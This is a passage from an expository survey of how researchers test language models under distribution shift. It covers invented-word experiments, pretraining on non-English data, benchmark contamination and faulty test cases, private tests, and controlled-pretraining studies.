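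Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the string experiment to two more datasets. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in the version they used, "turn left" appears in the training data only on its own. In GeoQuery, a model turns questions about geography into database queries, and in the split they used, the test queries combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. The table gives accuracy in percent for T5, BART (another pretrained model) and a Transformer trained from scratch.

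| Test | Model | Real words | Consonant-vowel strings | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | T5 | 82.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| COGS | BART | 78.6 | 44.5 | 33.5 |
| COGS | Transformer, no pretraining | 56.1 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| SCAN | T5 | 70.3 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| SCAN | BART | 63.1 | 37.7 | 23.9 |
| SCAN | Transformer, no pretraining | 64.8 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| GeoQuery | T5 | 54.1 | 43.3 | 43.1 |
| GeoQuery | BART | 48.2 | 40.8 | 41.4 |
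| GeoQuery | Transformer, no pretraining | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

On COGS and SCAN, T5 beats the Transformer with real words but loses to it when strings replace them. Most of the models varied by 10 points or more between training runs on SCAN, but T5's fall of at least 50 points is too large to be noise.

The size of the effect on COGS is less certain. With the same kinds of string, T5 lost 14 to 19 points in the 2022 experiment and 33 to 35 points here. In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky fine-tuned T5 for 300,000 steps on the strings and 60,000 on the original words, and the longer training may have made the drop smaller.

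### Are the strings harder for other reasons?

The Transformer's steady scores are a weaker control than they seem, because a model trained from scratch can give every word in its dataset a separate vocabulary entry. Changing "hedgehog" to "bahufowu" then only renames an entry and leaves the learning problem the same. T5 has to assemble the new word from several pieces and reproduce them all in the right order, so its accuracy could fall for that reason alone, whether or not it had ever read about hedgehogs.

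One model without pretraining, a network designed for compositional tasks called Neural-BTG, did get worse, with its accuracy on a random split of GeoQuery falling from 79.0% to between 65.8% and 69.0%. Losing exposure from pretraining can't explain this drop, since the model had none. T5 and BART also lost some accuracy on the random split, which doesn't hold out any particular combination for the test. T5 lost 3 to 4 points there, compared with 11 on the split with new combinations.

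Kim, Linzen and Smolensky wrote 12,000 new test sentences as a more direct control. These use the held-out words in the same contexts as in training, for instance with the hedgehog as the subject again. If a string is hard only because it is strange, accuracy should fall on these sentences too. The table compares them with the lexical cases, which use the words in new contexts.

| Form of the held-out words | Same context as in training | New context |
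|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Random letters, short | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| Random letters, long | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| Consonant-vowel, short | 69.9% | 74.0% |
| Consonant-vowel, long | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| New embedding, random start | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| New embedding, average start | 37.9% | 7.0% |
| New embedding, from unused entries | 40.4% | 6.8% |

With strings, T5 did at least as well in new contexts as in familiar ones. The strings made every sentence harder, but moving the word to a new role added no further difficulty. The experiment therefore shows that T5 benefits from knowing the word "hedgehog", but it provides no evidence that T5 had been relying on sentences with a hedgehog as the object. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky call the whole drop an overestimation due to exposure, which is fair if exposure includes general familiarity with a word. But the drop is weak evidence that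 T5 can't generalize to new combinations.

The result differs with new embeddings, where accuracy was 31 to 43 points lower in new contexts than in familiar ones. The strangeness of the word therefore doesn't account for the whole loss. The models had also learned the training examples perfectly. About 97% of their answers on the lexical cases contained a new word, so they could produce the new words but used them in wrong answers.

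Even so, the starting values of the embeddings made a large difference, although none of the versions appeared in pretraining. A pretrained network has adapted to the embeddings of its existing words, and a single training sentence may not be enough to make a new embedding work with the network. Without pretraining, all the embeddings start out equally meaningless. This may be why a small T5 trained from scratch got 75% in this set-up, compared with 28% for the fully pretrained one.

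The researchers also pretrained small T5 models on increasing amounts of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 75% without pretraining to 52% with 50 million tokens, then rose to 79% with 100 million. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the amount of text (−0.29, p = 0.07), so the results do not clearly show that more pretraining steadily makes the problem worse.

A cleaner experiment would be to delete every sentence in which "hedgehog" is the grammatical object, keep the other sentences that contain the word, and pretrain again on that corpus. This would separate the effect of knowing the word from the effect of having seen the combination. It would be the text equivalent of training CLIP on LAION-Natural.

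### Pretraining on other languages and on code

If exposure to the test words explained the benefit of pretraining, a model pretrained without any English should benefit little. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested this on both English benchmarks. The SCAN column below gives accuracy on commands that combine "jump" with other words, when "jump" appeared only on its own in training.

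| Network | Pretraining data | COGS | SCAN, "jump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marian | none | 62.7% | 2.9% |
| Marian | German-to-French translation | 83.4% | 62.7% |
| T5 | none | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| T5 | mostly English web pages | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| mT5 | 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4% | 9.7% |
| CodeT5 | mostly program code | 82.6% | 5.2% |
| Protein T5 | protein sequences | 16.1% | 0.0% |

The Marian result is the most informative, because mT5's pretraining data included some English and CodeT5's included some ordinary text. Marian was trained to translate German into French, so it can't have learned from pretraining how English speakers use "hedgehog", yet it improved by 21 points on COGS and matched T5.

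It is less clear what the model did learn. One hypothesis from *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) is that pretraining helps a model substitute similar words for one another. Orhan doubts this because a German-French model would not know which English words are similar. Pretraining may instead teach a more general skill, such as carrying words from the input to the right places in the output. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as filling slots in fixed templates. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) found that a standard network with a copying mechanism could solve most of the noun cases without pretraining.

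The near-identical COGS scores probably make the models look more alike than they are. A model that solved all 18 lexical cases and none of the structural ones would score 85.7%, and four of the five pretrained models are just below that. On "jump", which leaves more room for differences, the English T5 was far ahead, and knowledge of the English verb may well have helped. But Marian reached most of T5's score without that knowledge, and BART, which was pretrained on English, scored only 0.4% in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

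The protein result suggests that pretraining on arbitrary sequences doesn't help, but Orhan had to replace the protein model's vocabulary and learn all its embeddings during fine-tuning. Untrained embeddings also did badly in pretrained networks in the 2022 experiment, so the mismatch between the new embeddings and the pretrained network could account for part of the low score.

Orhan's findings and the string experiments are compatible. A model can score high on COGS without having seen the test words in pretraining, but T5 does worse when those words are much stranger than the rest of the sentence. Nearly all English words were strange to the German-French model, and fine-tuning trained it on thousands of sentences made of them. A held-out noun therefore did not stand out the way "bahufowu" does among words T5 saw in pretraining. Running the string experiment on Marian would test this explanation.

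### Invented words for current models

Studies of recent language models also use invented words, usually in prompts instead of fine-tuning data. *DecompSR* (2025) tests spatial reasoning by having a model read a short description and combine several steps to work out where things are. It replaces the English with nonsense words and shows the model five examples in both versions, so that the model can infer what the words mean without a direct translation.

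| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, nonsense | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 37% | 99% | 51% |
| 2 | 60% | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 29% | 14% | 65% | 34% |

These OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 show large drops in accuracy, but the largest or nearly the largest drop is on one-step problems, where there is hardly anything to combine. The models seem to have failed mainly at learning the vocabulary from five examples. Like the familiar-context sentences for COGS, the one-step problems show that a fall in accuracy on invented words need not be a failure of composition.

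Fu and Frank (2024), in *Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI*, used invented data to control for leakage in a test of inference. For example, a model learns separately what "tries to" implies and that a dog is a pet. It then has to work out that "a man tries to catch his dog" leaves open whether he catches his pet. They report that such combinations remained difficult for large models such as Llama.

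Other studies find that models can extend patterns to invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models accept and avoid the same new combinations as people. English speakers avoid "the asleep child", for instance, but accept "the sleeping child". The models made sense of new combinations but did not learn to avoid the ones that people avoid. Memorised examples can't explain either result, because the test words were invented. COGS could not have revealed the failure to avoid combinations, since it contains only ones that speakers accept.

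An invented word can still have familiar parts. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used a wug test, in which models had to form the plurals of invented nouns, with 30 nouns in each of four languages (Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish). The researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one, much as "candle" might become "pandle". The new word seems natural to human participants, but it keeps the original ending, which usually determines the plural, so a model could get the plural right by analogy with the original word. Accuracy followed the size of a language's community more closely than the complexity of its grammar, presumably because larger communities produce more text to learn from. Exposure to the language can thus matter even when the test word is new.

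*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on rules from small invented languages. To check whether the models could have seen the rules before, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, which appeared between one and four times in some of the corpora, in unrelated contexts. They conclude that direct recall is an implausible explanation for the models' successes, but say the search can't prove that the models had never seen the rules. A search for strings would also miss a rule that appears in the corpora with different words.

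## How can a shift be shown when the pretraining data cannot be inspected?

The researchers who tested models on invented languages could search eight large corpora because those corpora are open. The developers of the leading commercial language models do not publish their pretraining data, so outside researchers cannot search it and have to show in some other way that a test differs from it.

### Why there may be nothing to compare with the test

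A classifier fine-tuned on expert film reviews has a training set that anyone with a copy can compare with the test reviews. Someone who asks a general language model to classify the same reviews supplies only an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples. The weights don't change, so there is no separate training set. Any shift must be between the test reviews and the data the developer used in earlier training stages, and Wang and colleagues would class most of those distributions as partially observable or unobservable. Researchers who call a test out-of-distribution for such a model are assuming the shift, a practice that Hupkes and colleagues found to be growing.

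Yu and colleagues report a result that is hard to interpret without access to the pretraining data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was far better than its predecessor, GPT-3, on standard language tasks. On GLUE-X, a benchmark of shifted language tasks, it was only slightly better, and it did not beat ELECTRA-large, a smaller pretrained model. Yu and colleagues conclude that more parameters and more data do not fully solve the problem of generalization under shift. That may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the GLUE-X tests resembled GPT-3.5's training text. The low score could come from unfamiliar inputs, hard questions, or labelling conventions that a fine-tuned model learns from its training set and a prompted model has to guess.

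One option is to use a reference distribution other than the pretraining data. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, write that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution "became blurry" for models trained on web-scale text. They count a request as in-distribution if it falls within the scope of a deployed assistant. Their detector learns only from in-scope text. It records which internal features of Google's Gemma 2 models are active in each layer and flags text for which the active features change from layer to layer in unusual ways.

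In one analysis, a detector that checked each layer of Gemma separately had an average AUROC of 0.84, where AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random out-of-scope text as stranger than a random in-scope one. Checking pairs of features in neighbouring layers raised the average to 0.92. Such a detector is useful for sending requests to the right assistant. But the experiments used public datasets, such as newsgroup posts and film reviews, that may well have been in Gemma's pretraining data. The detector can therefore identify a change of subject even if the model was trained on that subject.

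### The scoring rule as part of the evaluation distribution

A language model's score depends on more than the questions. Zhao, in the July 2026 monograph, therefore describes a benchmark by an evaluation distribution with three parts:

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score

Q_prompt covers the questions, Q_format the way the benchmark presents them, and Q_score the rule or judge that marks the answers. Real use can differ from the benchmark in any of the three. Benchmarks that ask the same questions still have different evaluation distributions if one requires an exact match, another relies on human raters and a third uses another language model as judge. Zhao calls the formula schematic. Multiplying the parts would be literally correct only if they varied independently, and they often don't. For example, multiple-choice questions usually come with exact matching.

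*OODBench* shows how much the format can matter. The benchmark asks whether an image contains a given object, and it labels each image-object pair as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A second run added a sentence telling the model to break the information down step by step. The table gives accuracy in percent on the in-distribution pairs and on OOD-H, the hardest group.

| Model | Prompt | In-distribution | OOD-H | Drop in points |
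|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | plain | 91.1 | 63.5 | 27.6 |
| Gemini | step by step | 94.4 | 73.5 | 20.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | plain | 90.9 | 59.1 | 31.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | step by step | 93.2 | 69.3 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | plain | 92.7 | 66.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | step by step | 74.5 | 61.1 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | plain | 84.8 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | step by step | 65.0 | 64.4 | 0.6 |

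The images and objects were the same for both prompts. The extra sentence nearly removed LLaVA-NeXT's drop, but only because the model got much worse on the in-distribution pairs. Gemini's drop shrank because it got better on the hard pairs. A drop measured with a single prompt is therefore a weak basis for ranking models by robustness.

The scoring rule can also change the size of the measured drop. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and a shift lowers the accuracy of each step from 90% to 80%. If the steps succeed independently, the share of fully correct answers falls from 35% to 11%. The same shift therefore shows up as a drop of 10 points if each step earns credit and 24 points if only perfect answers count. Zhao discusses a related effect in claims that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, where a pass mark can make steady progress look like a jump.

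It still makes sense to keep the scoring rule apart from the other two parts, because a new prompt or format changes the model's input, while a new judge changes only the mark. A lower mark for the same answers therefore does not show that the model has failed to generalise. The exception is a model trained to score well with one particular judge. Zhao warns that such a model may not be robust to another judge, which would be a real failure under shift.

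### Example, domain and rule

An input can be new to a model at several levels. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) told ChatGPT that "Cat" goes with 10 and "Fish" with 25, and asked what goes with "Bird". ChatGPT replied that many rules would fit. When they added that "Deer" goes with 17 and "Dog" with 13, it found the rule, which is to multiply the number of letters by the first letter's place in the alphabet and add one. This gives 9 for "Bird".

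The example was probably new to the model, since few people would have written down this exact puzzle, but the domain, word puzzles, was not. The rule is harder to classify, because counting letters and numbering the alphabet are not new, but the formula as a whole may be. The puzzle and its solution are now online, so even the example may not be new to later models.

The table lists the available methods and what each can show. "No" means the method cannot show it, even if it is true.

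| Method | That the example is new | That the domain is new | That the rule is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an open corpus | yes, apart from rewordings | only with a reliable way to recognise the domain | no |
| Using material dated after the training cutoff | usually | no | only if the rule itself changed after the cutoff |
| Collecting new data | yes, for models trained earlier | no | no |
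| Keeping the test private | yes, if nothing leaks | no | no |
| Using a proxy model | no | no | no |
| Controlling all of the pretraining data | yes | yes | yes |

### Searches, dates and new photographs

If a model's corpus is open, a search can find copies of a test item, and a classifier can count the items from a whole domain, as the LAION experiments did for renditions. For a closed model, researchers can search only some other corpus, such as a public web crawl. A match is fairly good evidence that the model saw the item, because the developer probably collected many of the same pages. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model didn't see it, since the developer may have bought or generated data that no public crawl contains.

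A document's date can show that it was not in the pretraining data, so nobody has to search the data. If a developer stopped collecting data in January, the model cannot have learned from a court judgment issued in March. The cutoff must cover every stage of training, including later updates, and the model must not have web access during the test. A later date does not by itself show a shift, because the judgment may quote a statute and several earlier cases at length, and it belongs to the same domain as the judgments in the training data.

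When a rule changes, a researcher can use dated material to demonstrate a concept shift without seeing any of the pretraining data. Zhao lists new laws and new programming interfaces among the shifts that affect language models. If a parliament changed a statute in February, for example, the correct answers to some questions changed on a known date.

Dates also make it possible to estimate how much exposure helps. Suppose model A, with a January cutoff, correctly answers 80% of questions about last year's judgments and 68% of questions about this spring's. The spring questions may be harder. Model B, with a June cutoff, scores 79% and 77% on the same two sets. Difficulty then explains about 2 points of A's 12-point drop, and the other 10 probably come from A's lack of exposure to the spring judgments. This estimate assumes that A's score would have dropped as much as B's if A had also been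 trained on those judgments.

ObjectNet consists of photographs taken for a similar purpose. The date on which the photographers took them guarantees that they were new. Yu and colleagues treat the large drop in ImageNet models' performance on ObjectNet as confirmation that using new photographs prevented leakage. The drop is poor evidence of that, because the unusual viewpoints and backgrounds could have caused it on their own.

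Once a web crawl has picked up ObjectNet's photographs, they are no longer guaranteed to be new to models trained on that crawl. A table comparing an old model with a recent one on ObjectNet could then mix two different tests without any sign of it. The crawl might also contain the photographs without the names of the objects, so a model could have seen the inputs but not the answers. New photographs would restore the guarantee for current models, but the new scores would not be comparable with older ones unless someone retested the older models.

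### A coding benchmark that entered the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories, is a documented case of such ageing. A model receives a program and a description of a fault, and test cases then check the model's repair. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit with two separate findings and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder, a technology news site, covers the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

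One finding was that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, so a correct repair to one of those problems may come from memory. This shows that those problems are not new to the models, but not how the models would score on new problems of the same kind.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which is 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had test cases that rejected correct repairs. This percentage is not the share of problems that models had seen, and it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems with a high failure rate. If the other 362 problems had no faulty test cases, the share for the full set would be 16.4%.

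Memorised repairs raise a model's score, while faulty test cases lower it. Suppose that a model can solve 70% of such problems when they are new, and that it has memorised repairs to a tenth of the set, all with sound test cases. Memorisation adds 3 points, because the model would otherwise fail 30% of that tenth. If faulty test cases reject every repair to another 16.4% of the problems, they remove about 11.5 points. The model then scores 61.5%, below the 70% it would solve if the problems were new, even though it had seen part of the test.

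In Zhao's terms, overlap concerns the prompts and faulty test cases concern the scoring rule. Writing new problems would remove the overlap but could easily repeat the scoring faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

### Private tests

One approach is to test models on problems that have never been public, which they could not have memorised from the web. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of the environments, but *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives the best score by a leading AI model as 0.50%.

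By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation reports both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

If the scored games stayed secret, these results cannot come from memorised solutions. But they don't show that this kind of game was new to the model, because anyone who knows the format can build similar games and train on them. The rise since March could come from better general learning, practice on similar games, or both. The 37-point gap between the two set-ups comes from the format, and keeping the games secret does not control for that.

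The foundation calls the test set semi-private. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the games to the company's servers, so their secrecy depends partly on what the company does with its records. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Using other models to find unfamiliar examples

*OODBench* (February 2026) uses two proxy models to choose its examples. The images come from public collections, namely COCO, LVIS and the street scenes in nuScenes and Cityscapes. CLIP and BLIP-2, both trained on image-text pairs, score how well an object's name fits an image that contains the object. If S(x, c) is the score of image x with name c, a proxy flags the pair as OOD when

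S(x, c) < 0.05, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other candidate name c′

Pairs that both proxies flag form OOD-H, and pairs that only one flags form an easier group, OOD-S. People then inspect a sample of the results.

The second condition is easy to meet. If the candidates include the other objects in the picture, only one name can have the highest score, so a kitchen scene with twelve objects yields at least eleven flagged pairs. This partly fits the paper's definition of OOD, which covers objects that are not the main subject of a picture or that have an unusual appearance. But such objects can be very common in training images. The label describes how well an object stands out to CLIP and BLIP-2, so linking it to another model's training data requires separate evidence.

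*OODBench* built pairs from training images by the same rules as its benchmark and looked for matches in the training data of 50 open models. For 49 of the models, the estimated share of pairs with a match was below 5%, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The paper infers that the pairs would also be out-of-distribution for at least 89% of comparable models. This method checks actual training data, but a model may have trained on an image even if the pair is missing. For example, the training data may include a kitchen photograph with a caption that never mentions the fork in it. The inference to other models also treats the 50 as independent, although *OODBench* notes that such models often train on shared collections such as LAION and COCO.

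For closed models, the evidence for a shift is the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% on in-distribution pairs to 65.1% on OOD-H, and the closed models' drops were within the range of the open models' drops. The researchers infer from this that the pairs are OOD for the closed models too. The argument is circular if the same drop is also used to show that GPT-4o handles OOD data badly. Pairs that are merely hard to see would produce the same pattern.

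Difficulty also influenced the design. Most of the tested models were most accurate on pairs chosen by one proxy, least accurate on pairs chosen by two, and somewhat more accurate with three than with two. The researchers kept two proxies because they judged the resulting pairs closest to the likely OOD distribution of large models. Replacing one or both proxies changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points, so the selection is stable. But the replacements also learned from image-text pairs and may well do poorly on the same objects. The alignment score of Teterwak and colleagues had the same weakness. A better check would compare pairs with and without a match in an open model's training data, after equalising the size and visibility of the objects.

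### Experiments that control all of the pretraining data

Researchers who train their own model can decide which rules its data contain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) does this to study chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers hypothesize that these steps approximate reasoning patterns from the training data. To test this, they built DataAlchemy, an abstract environment in which they train language models from scratch and then change the task, length or format of the test.

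In an invented example of such a design, a model learns separately to move each letter of a four-letter string one place forward in the alphabet and to reverse a string. The test could then change the task by requiring both operations, the length by using eight letters, or the format by presenting the instruction differently. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" once the test moves beyond the training distribution.

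This is stronger evidence of a failure under shift than a low score from a commercial model, because the researchers know what the training data lacked. In tests of length, however, accuracy on whole chains falls as the chains get longer, even if accuracy per step stays the same. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get a five-step chain fully correct 77% of the time and a twenty-step chain only 36% of the time. A failure to generalise to greater length would therefore have to appear as lower accuracy per step.

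The typo experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* uses a model's internal activity to measure how unfamiliar its input is. The researchers trained a 25-million-parameter network on 650 million tokens of TinyStories. On the same text, they fitted sparse autoencoders, which represent the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. In the layer they report, the average number of active features rose by nearly 30% when every word had a typo. The rise was almost proportional to the share of altered words.

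They also combine two signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score:

F(x) = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the data used to fit the autoencoder, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature is active on those data. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% adds 4.6 for each unit of strength. Computing the score requires access to the model's internal activity but not to a list of its pretraining texts. The score is easy to interpret in the TinyStories experiment because the reference data are the pretraining data.

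Ma and colleagues add a mathematical result about learning from examples in a prompt. They pretrain a transformer on many small regression problems, each with solved examples and a query, so that it learns to infer an unknown function without changing its weights. Pretraining problems come from a distribution π and test problems from μ. In simplified notation, the model's excess error on the test problems satisfies

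excess error ≤ 4R · √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) · E) + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the functions' values. E measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on the pretraining distribution, and B is the average squared error of that best predictor on the test problems. The χ² term measures the shift from π to μ.

Suppose the test contains only one kind of problem, drawn as in pretraining, and that kind makes up a fraction q of the pretraining problems. Then χ² + 1 = 1/q. If q is 2%, the first term grows by a factor of √50, or about 7. If q is one in a million, it grows by a factor of 1,000. A larger model and more pretraining data can make E small enough to compensate. But if the pretraining distribution gives the test problems zero probability, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

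In simulations by Ma and colleagues, the pretraining functions had random coefficients between −1 and 1. When some of the test functions' coefficients were restricted to values between 0 and 1, the error stayed close to its level without a shift. If ten coefficients were restricted this way, only one pretraining function in 1,024 would qualify, so the shift is larger than it may seem. They also tested coefficients from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, which go outside the pretraining support. They plot the errors for these tests but claim robustness only within the support.

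### Do small models tell us about large ones?

If a small model fails on a rule absent from its training data, this way of training does not guarantee that a model learns the rule. A large model could still pass the same test for two reasons. Its pretraining data may include the rule, so the test is no longer out-of-distribution for it. Or it may have learned something more general from more varied data, just as training on paintings and clip art helped image models with sketches. Only the second would contradict the small model's result, and we cannot tell from a closed model's score which reason applies.

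*At the Edge of Understanding* repeats the typo test on larger models with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words in each question, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Llama also had more active features when the questions contained typos, as the small model did.

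The resemblance is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The small model's pretraining text contained essentially no typos, but the web is full of them, so the larger models must have been trained on a great many. The researchers also fitted the small model's autoencoder to activity on its pretraining text, but for Llama they used an existing one fitted to activity on chat conversations, so extra features there indicate text unlike those chats. The result shows that typos disturb both kinds of model, but not that they disturb Llama because they are out-of-distribution.

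The pattern of the loss also raises doubts about that explanation. More than half of GPT-4o mini's loss in accuracy occurred when just 5% of words were altered, and going from 5% to 75% lowered accuracy by only another 6 points. If accuracy followed distance from the training data, we would expect a more gradual decline, like the nearly proportional rise in features in the small model. A few typos in key words might cause most of the loss, whether or not such typos appeared in the training data.

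A more informative approach is to train models of several sizes on the same controlled data and see whether the failure shrinks. The LAION-Natural experiments came close to this by varying the size of the training set instead, and the models' relative disadvantage on renditions stayed stable. That makes it more plausible to extrapolate to larger training sets, but the largest commercial models are far outside the range anyone has tested this way. Only their developers have the data and computing power to repeat a full training run with one domain left out.
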